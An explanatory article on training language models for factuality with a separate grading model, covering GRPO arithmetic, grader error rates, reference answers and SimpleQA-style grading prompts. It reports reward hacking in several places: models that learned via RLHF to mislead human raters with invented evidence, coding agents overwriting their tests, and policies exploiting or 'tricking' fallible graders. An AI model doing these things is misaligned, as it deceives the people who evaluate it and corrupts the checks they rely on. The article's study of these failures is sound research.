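# Using a separate grading model in place of human raters when training language models to be factual

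## How a grading model fits into reinforcement learning

A large language model first learns by predicting the next word across a large amount of text. It can then answer almost any question fluently, even when its answer is wrong. Reinforcement learning is one way to make it more factual. The model being trained, called the policy, answers a question, something scores the answer, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. For factual questions, the scorer is now usually a second language model, called the grader.

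The grader applies an older idea, "LLM-as-a-judge", in which a language model evaluates a text by following instructions that a developer wrote in ordinary language. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues published an early set of such instructions in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). With one of their prompts, the judge receives a correct answer and must compare the assistant's answer with it, find the mistakes, and give a rating from 1 to 10. Rating a finished chatbot doesn't change it, but ratings used in training change the model, so the judge's mistakes can change it too.

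### Once round the loop

*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) describes a complete training recipe for short factual questions. Yue and Vance trained two open models, of seven and eight billion parameters, to answer trivia questions or say "I don't know". One training step works as follows.

1. The training program draws 32 questions from a pool of 750.
2. The policy answers each question eight times. It picks its words partly at random, so the eight answers can differ.
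3. The grader reads each of the 256 answers next to its question and returns a verdict, accept or reject.
4. The program turns each verdict into a number, the reward: 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected one, 0.5 for "I don't know".
5. The training algorithm compares the rewards within each group of eight and updates the policy.

The run lasts 120 steps and takes about three hours on one graphics processor. The grader returns up to 30,720 verdicts in that time.

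The policy never sees the correct answer in this loop. It receives only a number for each answer it writes, so training can only promote answers that the policy already produces at least occasionally, though these can be very rare. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, trained models on factual recall and identified the training questions whose correct answer had not appeared in 128 attempts before training. These questions made up about 18% of the training data, yet training on them alone recovered about 83% of the total improvement. Over many rounds, the models sometimes produced a correct answer, and the reward then made it more frequent.

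### From verdicts to an update

The algorithm in both of these studies is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced for mathematics. It scores each answer against the other answers to the same question. If the group's rewards are r₁ to r₈, the advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

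If the grader accepts three of eight answers, the mean reward is 3/8, or 0.375, and the standard deviation is √(3 × 5)/8, about 0.484. An accepted answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484, about +1.29, and a rejected one has (0 − 0.375)/0.484, about −0.77. The algorithm assigns each answer's advantage to every word fragment in it, then raises the policy's probabilities for the fragments of the three accepted answers and lowers them for those of the other five.

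The size of the push depends on how unusual the verdict is within its group:

| Accepted, of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.484 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

When all the answers in a group get the same grade, the group provides no training signal because no answer differs from the average. Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero in this case. Such groups are common. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculated that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous on a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems. The percentage may differ for factual questions.

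The second row of the table is worrying for anyone who relies on a grader. If all eight answers are wrong and the grader accepts one by mistake, that answer gets the largest upward push possible in a group of eight, whereas with correct verdicts the model would have learned nothing from the group.

GRPO "does not decide truth by itself", as Bay and Yearick put it, because nothing in the formula refers to truth. If the question asks for the capital of Australia and the three accepted answers are two of "Canberra" and one of "Sydney", each gets +1.29. If one of the five rejected answers is "Canberra, in the Australian Capital Territory", which the grader wrongly rejected because of its longer wording, that correct answer gets −0.77, the same as "Melbourne".

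### The penalty, and two things called a "reference model"

Many training runs penalise the policy for drifting away from a copy of it saved before training. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over answers the policy now gives, of log(probability under the policy / probability under the copy). An answer that has become twice as likely contributes log 2, about 0.69. The algorithm maximises the reward term minus β times this divergence, where β is a weight the developer chooses.

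The penalty weight β varies widely between studies. Yue and Vance set it to 0.2, Shao and colleagues to 0.04, and Yang and colleagues to 0.001. Hugging Face's open-source training library sets it to zero by default, and its documentation, *GRPO Trainer*, describes leaving the penalty out as common practice. However, the studies it cites for this trained models to reason, and the evidence from training models to be factual gives less support for leaving the penalty out. When Yue and Vance removed it, between 22% and 94% of the policy's answers to new questions changed, and in two runs with a lenient grader, accuracy fell by half.

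Most papers call the untrained copy the "reference model", but the phrase sometimes means the model that does the scoring, as in a diagram by Sim, Pala and colleagues (2025) in *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards*. The copy only supplies probabilities, which show how far the policy has moved, while the scoring model supplies verdicts. The scoring model is the subject here, and from this point on it is called "the grader" and the other model the "frozen starting copy". "Frozen" is a slight simplification, since DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, replaced the copy with the latest policy every 400 steps.

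One might hope that the penalty protects the policy from a bad grader. It limits how far the policy moves, but it does not separate good verdicts from bad ones. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, worked out what an idealised GRPO update does when rewards are 0 or 1. Let σ be the standard deviation of the rewards under the policy before the update. Leaving aside a small smoothing constant, the odds that the updated policy gives an accepted answer are

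new odds = odds under the frozen starting copy × exp(1 / (βσ))

The multiplier is always greater than 1, so training makes acceptance more likely. A smaller β makes the multiplier larger. The probability of every accepted answer rises by the same factor, so the ratio of right to wrong answers among them stays the same.

In the Australian example, suppose each of the eight answers represents one eighth of the starting policy's probability, and set β to 1, a far heavier penalty than any quoted above. One idealised update raises the chance of an accepted answer from 37.5% to about 83%. "Sydney" rises from 12.5% to about 28%, while the correct answer with the longer wording falls from 12.5% to about 3.5%. Real training takes many small steps and caps the size of each, so these figures are not forecasts. But any 0-or-1 reward shifts probability toward accepted answers, whatever the reward measures.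 *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty checkers, also concludes that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including answers it accepts by mistake.

### What the grader has in front of it

Much therefore depends on what information the grader has. In reference-based grading, it has the correct answer or evidence that bears on the answer. In reference-free grading, it has only the question and the policy's answer, so it must rely on what it learned in its own training.

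Yue and Vance gave one grader, the nine-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-9B, two prompts that differed by a single line. Both asked whether a proposed answer was correct, yes or no, and they accepted the answer if "yes" was more probable than "no". The second prompt also stated the correct answer. Without that line, the grader accepted 70–80% of the untrained policies' answers, many of them wrong.

Giving the grader a reference answer also affected the results of training. Yue and Vance scored the trained models on new questions, with 100 for a right answer, 50 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong one. On one dataset of questions about well-known people and places, their Llama model averaged 80.7 before training, 81.7 after training with the reference-free grader and 85.9 after training with the reference-based one.

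*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) gives a reason to expect such a gap: a judge without a reference answer measures "plausibility, not correctness". A grader that can see the correct answer only has to recognise whether two phrases mean the same thing, rather than know the fact itself.

A reference-based grader may work from several kinds of material:

- **An answer key.** The grader compares the policy's answer with a stored one, the reference answer. Yang and colleagues showed theirs the question, the stored answer and the policy's answer, along with worked examples of acceptable rephrasing, and asked for a 1 or a 0.
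- **Retrieved documents.** Long answers rarely have a single stored counterpart, so a search system finds relevant texts and the grader checks the answer against them. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes two rewards of this type. One rises with the share of the answer's claims that the evidence supports. The other is all-or-nothing and turns on whether the answer contradicts the retrieved texts.
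- **Cited pages.** Here the policy names its own sources, and the grader checks whether each source's text is enough to establish the statement that cites it.
- **A rubric.** This is a written list of criteria for a good answer. Gupta and Joshi point out that a rubric adds a way to fail, since the grader can apply a criterion faithfully and the criterion itself can be wrong.

### Two kinds of mistake

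A grader that says only "accept" or "reject" can go wrong in two ways. A false positive is a wrong answer that it accepts, and a false negative is a right answer that it rejects. Yang and colleagues checked their grader, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-72B with the answer key in view, against human labels. For 100 answers from policies that had not yet had the training, the counts were:

| | People judged the answer right | People judged the answer wrong |
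|---|---|---|
| **Grader accepted** | 45 (true positives) | 0 (false positives) |
| **Grader rejected** | 11 (false negatives) | 44 (true negatives) |

The grader rejected 11 of 56 right answers, a false negative rate of about 20%, and accepted none of the 44 wrong ones, a false positive rate of zero. The overall agreement rate of 89% does not show that every mistake was a rejected right answer. Among 100 answers from trained policies, the grader rejected 5 of 64 right ones and accepted no wrong ones. This is a good result, but the sample is small. With no mistakes on 80 wrong answers, the actual false positive rate could still be nearly 4%, and these answers were only a few words long, about the easiest kind to check.

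Neither rate is the share of reinforced answers that are wrong. That share also depends on how often the policy is right. Suppose both error rates are 10% and the policy answers correctly 20% of the time. Of every 100 answers, the grader accepts 18 right ones and 8 wrong ones, so nearly a third of what training reinforces is false. On hard questions, then, a grader with respectable error rates can still do a lot of damage. (A common summary of the two rates is Youden's index, J, which is 1 minus both of them.)

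Wrong verdicts can come from the reference answer as well as the grader. Gupta and Joshi identify the reference answer as the earliest point where errors enter the loop, since it may be false or incomplete. Yue and Vance found a severe case in NQ-open, a set of real search queries with short stored answers. A program that compared the policy's answers with the stored ones rejected 37–39% of the answers that a stronger model, which could see the reference, counted as right. On their other two datasets, the figure was 4–13%.

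Software also introduces errors when it extracts the answer from the surrounding text. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that the choice of extraction method alone can change scores on a mathematics benchmark by up to 10 points. Yue and Vance largely avoided the problem by telling the policy to reply with only the answer, in a few words. There is much more to extract when a policy writes paragraphs.

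The grader can also misjudge answers. In a study that Gupta and Joshi report, a language model grading another mathematics benchmark accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. A rule-based checker on the same benchmark accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones. Gupta and Joshi also list a more drastic problem, in which the policy tampers with the checker. Coding agents have done this by overwriting the tests that score them, but a policy that can only write answers to trivia questions cannot alter its checker this way.

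## Why a model grades the answers instead of people

Developers have trained language models on people's judgements of whether answers are true. The simplest reason to use a grading model instead is that it is faster.

### The number of verdicts

The three-hour run that Yue and Vance describe needs up to 30,720 verdicts. A person who took 30 seconds over each would need 256 hours. Sharing the work among many people would help, but the run would still have to wait for them at each of its 120 steps, because the policy has to learn from one batch of 256 answers before it writes the next. Researchers also usually train more than once. Yue and Vance trained their two main models a total of 814 times, though some runs used a simple program as the scorer.

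Longer answers take more work to grade. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) graded 2,048 answers at every step, each against five to ten criteria, which comes to roughly 10,000 to 20,000 scores before each policy update.

People can't rate this many answers during training, but a model can still be trained on human judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a sample of answers in advance, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their ratings. It then scores the answers of the model being trained, much faster than people could. This would solve the problem of volume if the ratings were reliable, but the reward model also learns the raters' mistakes.

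### What human raters miss

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, OpenAI, 2021) applied RLHF to factual answers. It gave the language model GPT-3 a text-only web browser and trained the model to answer questions from a Reddit forum, quoting the pages it had read. For this, 56 contractors compared about 21,500 pairs of answers. At about ten minutes per comparison, that is roughly 3,600 hours of work. DeepMind's GopherCite, a year later, also learned from people's ratings of quoted evidence.

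The contractors judged whether each claim was common knowledge or supported by a reliable reference, and then which answer was more useful overall. They did not have to find out whether an answer was true, which Nakano and colleagues considered too difficult and subjective. Even so, two contractors agreed only 73% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance.

The ratings did improve the answers. The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers and kept the one that its reward model scored highest, and 56% of the time raters preferred that answer to one written by a person. But Nakano and colleagues did not directly test whether WebGPT invented fewer facts on these questions, because the contractors had trouble spotting subtle inventions. They also warned that their procedure gives models an incentive to "cherry-pick references that they expect labelers to find convincing".

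In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how such training affects raters' accuracy. They trained one model to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice, and another to write short programs. 35 experienced readers and 10 engineering and computing students judged outputs from before and after training. The readers had three minutes per answer, and the students had ten minutes per program. Raters were paid more for correct judgements.

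The false positive rates below are those of the human judges, on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task | What supplied the reward in training | Change in human approval | False positive rate before | False positive rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | A model of people's ratings of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | A model of people's general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
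| Programming | The two simplest tests for each program | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the models barely improved at the tasks. After training, the reading model was better at defending wrong options, for example by inventing more convincing evidence and contradicting itself less.

Later work has weakened this result. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models for the reading task were not given the passage. The policy was given only the beginning, which was not enough to answer 86–88% of the questions. For those questions, neither the policy nor the reward models had the information needed to identify the right option, so training could reward little except a persuasive argument.

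Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three settings with a newer model, gave both models the full passage, and made some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they removed the full passages, accuracy stayed near chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human study or retrain on the other two settings. Wen and colleagues told them that omitting the information was deliberate, since real raters often cannot check a long text either.

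The experiment is therefore poor evidence about RLHF in general, but it does show the danger of using a scorer that lacks the information needed to judge an answer. When Wen and colleagues trained models on the correct labels instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often. Access to that information may matter more than whether the scorer is a person.

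Experts also mislabel many claims. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in AI-written research reports on questions from their own fields. The researchers hid claims with known answers among them, and four fifths of these hidden claims contained a planted error. The specialists labelled only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly, so they must have mislabelled at least 24% of the planted errors.

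Over four more rounds, AI agents challenged the labels with evidence and the specialists decided each dispute. Their accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 90.9%. Seeing the claims again may have helped them, but the gain was large enough to suggest that people are more useful when they review a model's verdicts than when they judge first.

### Crowd workers and a model that searches

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024) compared human raters with a grading model in *Long-form factuality in large language models*. Their grader, SAFE, splits a long answer into single facts, searches Google for evidence about each one and checks whether the results support it. On about 16,000 facts that crowd workers had already labelled, SAFE's labels matched theirs 72% of the time. The researchers checked 100 of the disagreements and judged SAFE correct in 76. SAFE also cost less than a twentieth as much as the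 crowd workers.

If SAFE and the crowd workers were both right whenever they agreed, SAFE was wrong about roughly 7% of the facts and the crowd workers were wrong about at least 21%. This count excludes any errors they shared. The comparison was also uneven because the crowd workers used Wikipedia, while SAFE could search the open web.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a similar check of the grader with web access that OpenAI used to count factual errors in ChatGPT's answers. People who independently assessed the same claims agreed with the grader 75% of the time. When OpenAI inspected the disagreements, it found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did. OpenAI does not report there how many disagreements it inspected.

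Neither result necessarily holds for specialist material. On claims from research reports, Huang and colleagues found their checker 27.5 percentage points more accurate than SAFE. Their checker retrieves whole documents and generates follow-up questions about them, while SAFE relies on search snippets. The comparison may have favored their checker, because similar verification agents helped revise the benchmark's labels.

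### Giving the grader information the policy lacks

A grader can do more than imitate a careful reader, because developers can give it information that they withhold from the policy. Bhattarai and colleagues, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, designed their training around this difference. A 120-billion-parameter model read a collection of roughly 100,000 scientific and technical documents and wrote questions about them, each with a rubric. During training, the policy, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, saw only the question. The grader, with 20 billion parameters, also saw the source passage and the rubric, and awarded points for each criterion. The reward was

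reward = points awarded / points available

Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for the right conclusion, 3 for the main limitation and 2 for the correct technical term. An answer that omits only the limitation scores 0.7. Partial credit helps GRPO because it can still rank a group of incomplete answers that would all score zero under all-or-nothing grading.

The trained policy earned 71.7% of the available points on new questions, compared with 26.1% before training. A version trained to imitate written answers instead earned 41.8%. However, these points came from the same grader used to train the policy. Bhattarai and colleagues did not compare its scores with those of people or another grader, and they acknowledge that the policy may have learned to exploit the grader's weaknesses.

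Tests with fixed answers give some independent support. Accuracy rose by about 1 and 3 percentage points on two mathematics benchmarks, and by 8 to 9 points on two sets of difficult science questions. But this was a single run, and the policy started at 24–25% on the science questions, about what guessing among four options would give. Some of the gain may come from better handling of the test format.

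Giving a small grader the reference answer can also make up for its size. Yue and Vance compared a nine-billion-parameter grader that saw the reference answer with Claude Sonnet 5.5, a far stronger model that did not see it. They tried both graders on four combinations of policy and dataset. Excluding one run in which the policy ended up refusing every question, the resulting policies scored within 2 points of each other on a 100-point scale.

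However, little of the grader's factual knowledge reaches the model being trained. Yue and Vance estimate that this transfer adds about one correct answer per hundred new questions. Bhattarai and colleagues likewise expect training to pass on habits, such as precision and step-by-step justification, more than facts.

### Self-grading and simple rules

The policy cannot have the answer key while it answers, because it could just copy it, so grading with the key has to be a separate step. In principle, a copy of the policy could do the grading, since comparing two short phrases takes little knowledge. Developers have two reasons to prefer another model. They can keep it fixed while the policy changes, so the standard stays the same throughout training. It may also have different misconceptions, which matters most when there is no key. For example, a policy that has wrongly learned that Sydney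 is the capital of Australia will answer "Sydney" and, if it grades itself without a key, mark that answer correct.

This argument does not rule out self-grading, because Yue and Vance found that a majority vote among the policy's own answers can teach it when to say "I don't know" about as well as an answer key can.

A language model is useful as a grader even when it has the correct answer, because a few lines of code that compare two phrases can misjudge answers. Yue and Vance's program ignored capitals, punctuation and articles, and accepted an answer that matched a stored one or contained it as a whole phrase. A rule like this would accept "Sydney, not Canberra" when the correct answer is Canberra, and reject any correct wording that the key did not list.

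These mistakes had a large effect on NQ-open, the set of search queries on which the program rejected more than a third of correct answers. Before training, the Llama policy scored 61.1 on new questions. After training with the program as the grader, it scored 59.8 and answered "I don't know" to 70% of the questions. When the grader was instead a language model that saw the reference answer, the policy scored 65.1 after training.

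Longer text makes matching even harder. A paragraph can contain the right answer but deny it, attribute it to someone else or list it among several guesses. A program that looks for the phrase would accept all of these.

### What OpenAI has disclosed

OpenAI has published one clear statement that it trains this way, in the *Deep Research System Card* (2025), which describes a product that browses the web and writes reports with citations. According to the card, some of the training tasks had known answers and the more open-ended ones had rubrics. A "chain-of-thought model", which reasons in writing before giving a verdict, graded the responses against those answers and rubrics. The description of the training does not identify the grader or give its error rates.

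The same card describes a faulty answer key used in testing. OpenAI asked deep research questions about people to measure how often it invented facts, then found that some answers it had marked wrong were right. For example, the model could correctly list more of a well-known person's children than the outdated key contained. In training, a key like this would penalise the policy for finding newer information.

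The GPT-5 card is less specific about factual training. OpenAI writes that it trained the models to make fewer factual errors, but it describes the grader with web access only as an evaluation tool. The card is more specific about training against sycophancy, where OpenAI scored responses for it and used the score as a reward. The training section of OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) says that the company's reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning, but does not mention how OpenAI scores their answers.

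### Objections to replacing people

One objection is that a grader checks less than a person cares about. WebGPT's contractors considered whether an answer addressed the core question, how coherent it was and how much irrelevant material it contained. A grader that only compares a name with an answer key checks none of these. A rubric can add some of them, but only those its author thought to include. In practice, human ratings lose detail too. Nakano and colleagues trained WebGPT's reward model only on the contractors' final preferences, without their separate judgements of individual claims.

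Huang and colleagues point out that checking an answer against a source can miss errors, because the source may be outdated, disputed or selectively chosen.

In many cases, people still supply the correct answers used for grading. In the reading task that Wen and colleagues used, the correct options came from three to five people who had no time limit. Supplying correct answers is arguably a better use of human effort than rating answers one by one, because each correct answer can be reused. In Yue and Vance's run, 750 questions with stored answers can support 30,720 verdicts, or about 41 per question.

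But developers can also use a model to write the grading standard. In Bhattarai and colleagues' training run, a model wrote the rubrics, and the quality checks they describe covered structure, such as the number of criteria and whether each had a valid weight. A well-formed criterion that misstated its source would pass those checks, and the grader would then apply it.

The most serious objection is that a grader's agreement with people, the usual evidence that it works, is measured on one set of answers, and training then shifts the answers towards whatever the grader accepts. OpenAI itself warns that models may learn to "trick" fallible graders because successful attempts earn a high reward.

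A grader's agreement with people is also only as useful as those people's judgement is accurate. A grader that agreed perfectly with Wen and colleagues' readers would have accepted 65–70% of the trained models' wrong answers on the questions in the table. The usual measures of the trained policy may not reveal the damage either. Yue and Vance found policies that had stopped answering most questions of a kind they could answer before, although their accuracy and rate of "I don't know" looked normal.

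## Grading a short answer against a known correct answer

A question with a single short answer is the easiest kind to grade, because the grader only has to compare the policy's answer with the reference answer. But someone still has to decide how far off a number may be, or how to grade an answer that names two people.

### From three texts to a verdict

The best-known grader of this kind comes from SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of 4,326 short factual questions. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) required every question to have one indisputable answer that would not change over time. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" would fail because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm are both correct. The question would have to ask which city or which company.

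The grader is a ChatGPT model that replies with one letter meaning correct, incorrect or not attempted. An answer is correct if it contains everything important in the reference answer and contradicts none of it. It is incorrect if it contradicts the reference answer anywhere, even in a hedged guess. An answer that leaves out something important but contradicts nothing, such as "I don't know", counts as not attempted.

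Most of the prompt consists of worked examples and rules for specific cases. A misspelt name is marked correct if it is clearly the same name. "San Francisco" is also correct when the reference answer is "San Francisco, California". A number has to match the reference answer to its last significant figure, so if the reference is 120k, 124k is correct and 113k is not.

A question from a later version of the test shows how this differs from simple text matching. The question is how many kilometres long the Cape Town Cycle Tour was in 1989, and the stored answer is 105 km. One column gives the verdicts of a matching program that accepts any answer containing "105 km". The other two give the verdicts that the original SimpleQA prompt and a 2025 revision call for, although a real grader may not always follow its instructions.

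| Policy's answer | Matching program | Original prompt | Revised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It was 105 kilometres long." | Reject | Correct | Correct |
| "103 km" | Reject | Incorrect | Correct |
| "I think 105 km, but I'd have to check." | Accept | Correct | Correct |
| "Either 105 km or 110 km." | Accept | Incorrect | Not attempted |
| "I don't know." | Reject | Not attempted | Not attempted |

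The program accepts any list that includes the right answer, so a policy trained against it could raise its reward by listing more candidates. It also marks "I don't know" wrong unless the developer adds a separate rule.

### Why researchers rewrote the prompt

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, looked for answers that the original grader graded inconsistently. They collected answers from several models, ran the grader ten times on each with a lot of randomness, and read the answers whose grades disagreed most. Four patterns recurred: correct answers with extra information, numbers that were nearly right, claims that the information does not exist, and vague refusals.

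The original grading rule was very strict on long numbers. Edinburgh Castle had 2,111,578 visitors in 2018, and the grader marked 2,111,532 as incorrect. One of the prompt's own examples contradicts the rule by accepting a height of 1.75 metres when the reference answer is 1.73. Haas and colleagues instead added an acceptable range to each numerical reference answer. Small counts, up to 50, must match exactly. Most quantities between 50 and 10,000 have a margin of about 1%, and larger ones about 5%. On the same 1,073 questions, this change raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 56.5% to 58.4%.

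However, the ranges can be too generous. The castle question asks for the exact number of visitors, but its range starts at 2,006,000, so an answer can be off by 100,000 and still pass.

The revised prompt also tells the grader to ignore everything except the direct answer, unless the rest contradicts the reference answer. This makes the grades more consistent but leaves the extra detail unchecked. When asked who governed Assam from February to May 1949, one model correctly named Sri Prakasa and added that he served until May 1950, a year after the end date in the question. Under the new rule, the grader doesn't have to check which date is right. If a developer used this prompt in training, the model would get the same reward whether the extra detail was true or invented.

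*Judging the Judges* (2024) has stricter guidelines for human markers, which allow extra information only if it is not incorrect. Markers therefore have to check the extra information, and a short reference answer does not help them do this.

Haas and colleagues also changed how the grader treats answers that list several candidates. The grader now judges the candidate the answer settles on, and marks the answer as not attempted if it never settles on one. The original prompt marked such answers incorrect. They wanted listing guesses to bring no benefit, but in training that depends on the reward for abstaining. With Yue and Vance's rewards, which gave 0.5 for "I don't know", an uncommitted list would earn 0.5 under the revised prompt and nothing under the original.

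Ko, Chae and colleagues (2025), in *KoSimpleQA*, found a different weakness. Their test has 938 questions about Korean culture, and GPT-4o grades the answers. With the original prompt, it excused three kinds of wrong answer as "not attempted":

- **False refusals**, which give an invented reason for not answering. One answer stated that there were no clear records of the first non-Italian to receive the International Puccini Award. It was Sumi Jo.
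- **Irrelevant answers.** A question asked for the courtesy name of one Joseon painter, and the answer described another painter.
- **Gibberish**, including text that mixes languages.

Ko and colleagues added examples of all three to the prompt, marked as incorrect. They then reviewed answers from one 14-billion-parameter Korean model. The grader's agreement with human experts on which answers were incorrect and which were not attempted rose from 75.27% to 97.58%. These figures do not measure how well the grader separates right answers from wrong ones.

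The two revised prompts also differ slightly in which answers they count as incorrect rather than not attempted. Haas and colleagues list "I cannot find any information" about the subject as an example of not attempting the question. Ko and colleagues count a claim that no record exists as incorrect if a record does exist. Both rulings are defensible, because the first answer describes the model's own knowledge and the second makes a false claim about the world. Many real answers fall between the two, and how they are graded in training could affect whether the policy learns to admit ignorance or to make excuses.

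### What strict matching rejects

Simple programs are still attractive because they are fast. They are especially attractive in mathematics, where the policy can put its final answer in a marked box. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how many correct answers are rejected by Prime Verifier, a widely used program of this kind that recognises some equivalent expressions as well as exact matches.

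A seven-billion-parameter model wrote four answers to each of more than 250,000 problems. Xu and colleagues gave two language models the 226,000 boxed answers that Prime Verifier had rejected, along with the reference answers. Both models judged 87,000 of the rejected answers, or 38.5%, to be correct. The 38.5% is a share of the rejected answers, so it is not the false negative rate. The researchers read 200 of the 87,000 answers and disagreed with the models on one.

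The most common cause was ordinary language in either the reference answer or the model's answer. The next was formatting, such as a missing space, and then notation, such as an interval in one answer and an inequality in the other. The study covers only mathematics, but most factual answers are written in ordinary language, and Yue and Vance's program had similar trouble with NQ-open.

These mistakes waste training data. Early in one training run, the program rejected all eight answers to about 50% of the questions, while language models rejected all eight for only 35%. GRPO gets no training signal from a group in which every answer is rejected, so the program was discarding useful questions. Many of these were hard questions, where the policy's few right answers are especially valuable.

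Grading every answer with a large language model would fix this, but Xu and colleagues considered it too slow and expensive. Instead, they trained TinyV, a small grader with 1.5 billion parameters, on 159,000 examples. Prime Verifier still checks every answer first. If it accepts the answer, the reward is 1. If it rejects the answer, TinyV reads the question, the reference answer and the policy's answer, and decides whether to overturn the rejection. This adds about 6% to the cost of training.

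TinyV can reduce false negatives, but it cannot reject a wrong answer that Prime Verifier has accepted. It can also add false positives, and policies have learned to exploit other trained graders.

Xu and colleagues trained two models with and without TinyV. The table gives their accuracy in percent:

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B, program alone | Qwen2.5-7B, with TinyV | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, program alone | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with TinyV |
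|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6 | 68.7 | 62.7 | 69.1 |
| MATH | 72.4 | 73.4 | 79.8 | 80.8 |
| AMC | 44.6 | 43.4 | 48.2 | 53.0 |
| Olympiad Bench | 31.7 | 32.4 | 38.0 | 37.0 |

The largest gains were on HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 problems that Xu and colleagues selected because their answers are hard to match. They also trained on problems where Prime Verifier was known to reject right answers. The average gain on the other three tests was only 0.2 points for the first model and 1.6 for the second. Prime Verifier scored those three tests, so it may have missed some of the improvement, but TinyV still seems to help mainly with the kind of question it was built for.

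### What the reference answer adds

Without a reference answer, Yue and Vance's grader accepted most answers. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, found that grading models have the most trouble with questions they can't answer correctly themselves.

Researchers collected 1,200 answers from six models to 200 questions. Most of the questions were about business and finance, and the rest tested mathematics and reasoning. The answers were longer than those in SimpleQA and often included calculations. Human annotators (financial professionals for the finance questions) marked an answer wrong if any part of it was wrong. Five of the six models then graded the answers, both with and without a correct solution written by a person. The researchers could therefore compare each model's grading on questions it had answered correctly with its grading on questions it had answered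 incorrectly.

They measured agreement with the human marks using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A value of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Grader | Questions it got right: no reference | Questions it got right: with reference | Questions it got wrong: no reference | Questions it got wrong: with reference |
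|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

Without a reference answer, all five graders did little better than chance on the questions they had got wrong. A correct reference raised all their scores to at least 0.56. The margins of error are wide, about 0.14 either way for GPT-4o on those questions, but the improvement is much larger.

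A grader's own answer is a poor substitute for a verified one. When GPT-4o used its own response as the reference on questions it had got wrong, its kappa was 0.13, slightly lower than with no reference. A better prompt or a second opinion from the same model would not supply the correct answer either. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) had already reported that models could accurately grade questions they had answered wrongly when given a reference answer.

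Some tests overstate how much a reference answer helps a judge. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge with the reference answer had a balanced accuracy of 0.919, compared with 0.645 when it had neither the reference nor any background knowledge. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. It equals (1 + J)/2, where J is Youden's index, so J rose from 0.29 to about 0.84. However, the right answers in this test repeated the reference answer, which made them easy to accept. A model in training will phrase many of its right answers differently.

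The same study found that a reference can harm grading when it is only one of many acceptable answers. A judge given a reference summary tended to flag more correct sentences in other summaries, but the increase was statistically significant under only one of two scoring methods.

### Wrong and outdated reference answers

A grader that relies on an answer key will also repeat the key's mistakes. Krumdick and colleagues tested this by editing correct solutions to reach a wrong answer in the same style. On the questions that GPT-4o could answer, the graders' kappa was 0.69 with the correct solution, 0.50 with a solution to an unrelated question, 0.46 with no solution and 0.21 with the wrong solution. With a wrong reference, the graders mostly erred by rejecting right answers, though occasionally a grader identified the reference as wrong and did not follow it.

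Answer keys written by models can contain many errors. Krumdick and colleagues checked 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench (introduced by Zheng, Chiang and colleagues) and found 15 with a wrong answer or invalid reasoning. But experts can check model-written answers instead of writing every reference themselves. Solutions that GPT-4o wrote and experts confirmed gave a kappa of 0.61, fairly close to the 0.69 for human-written ones.

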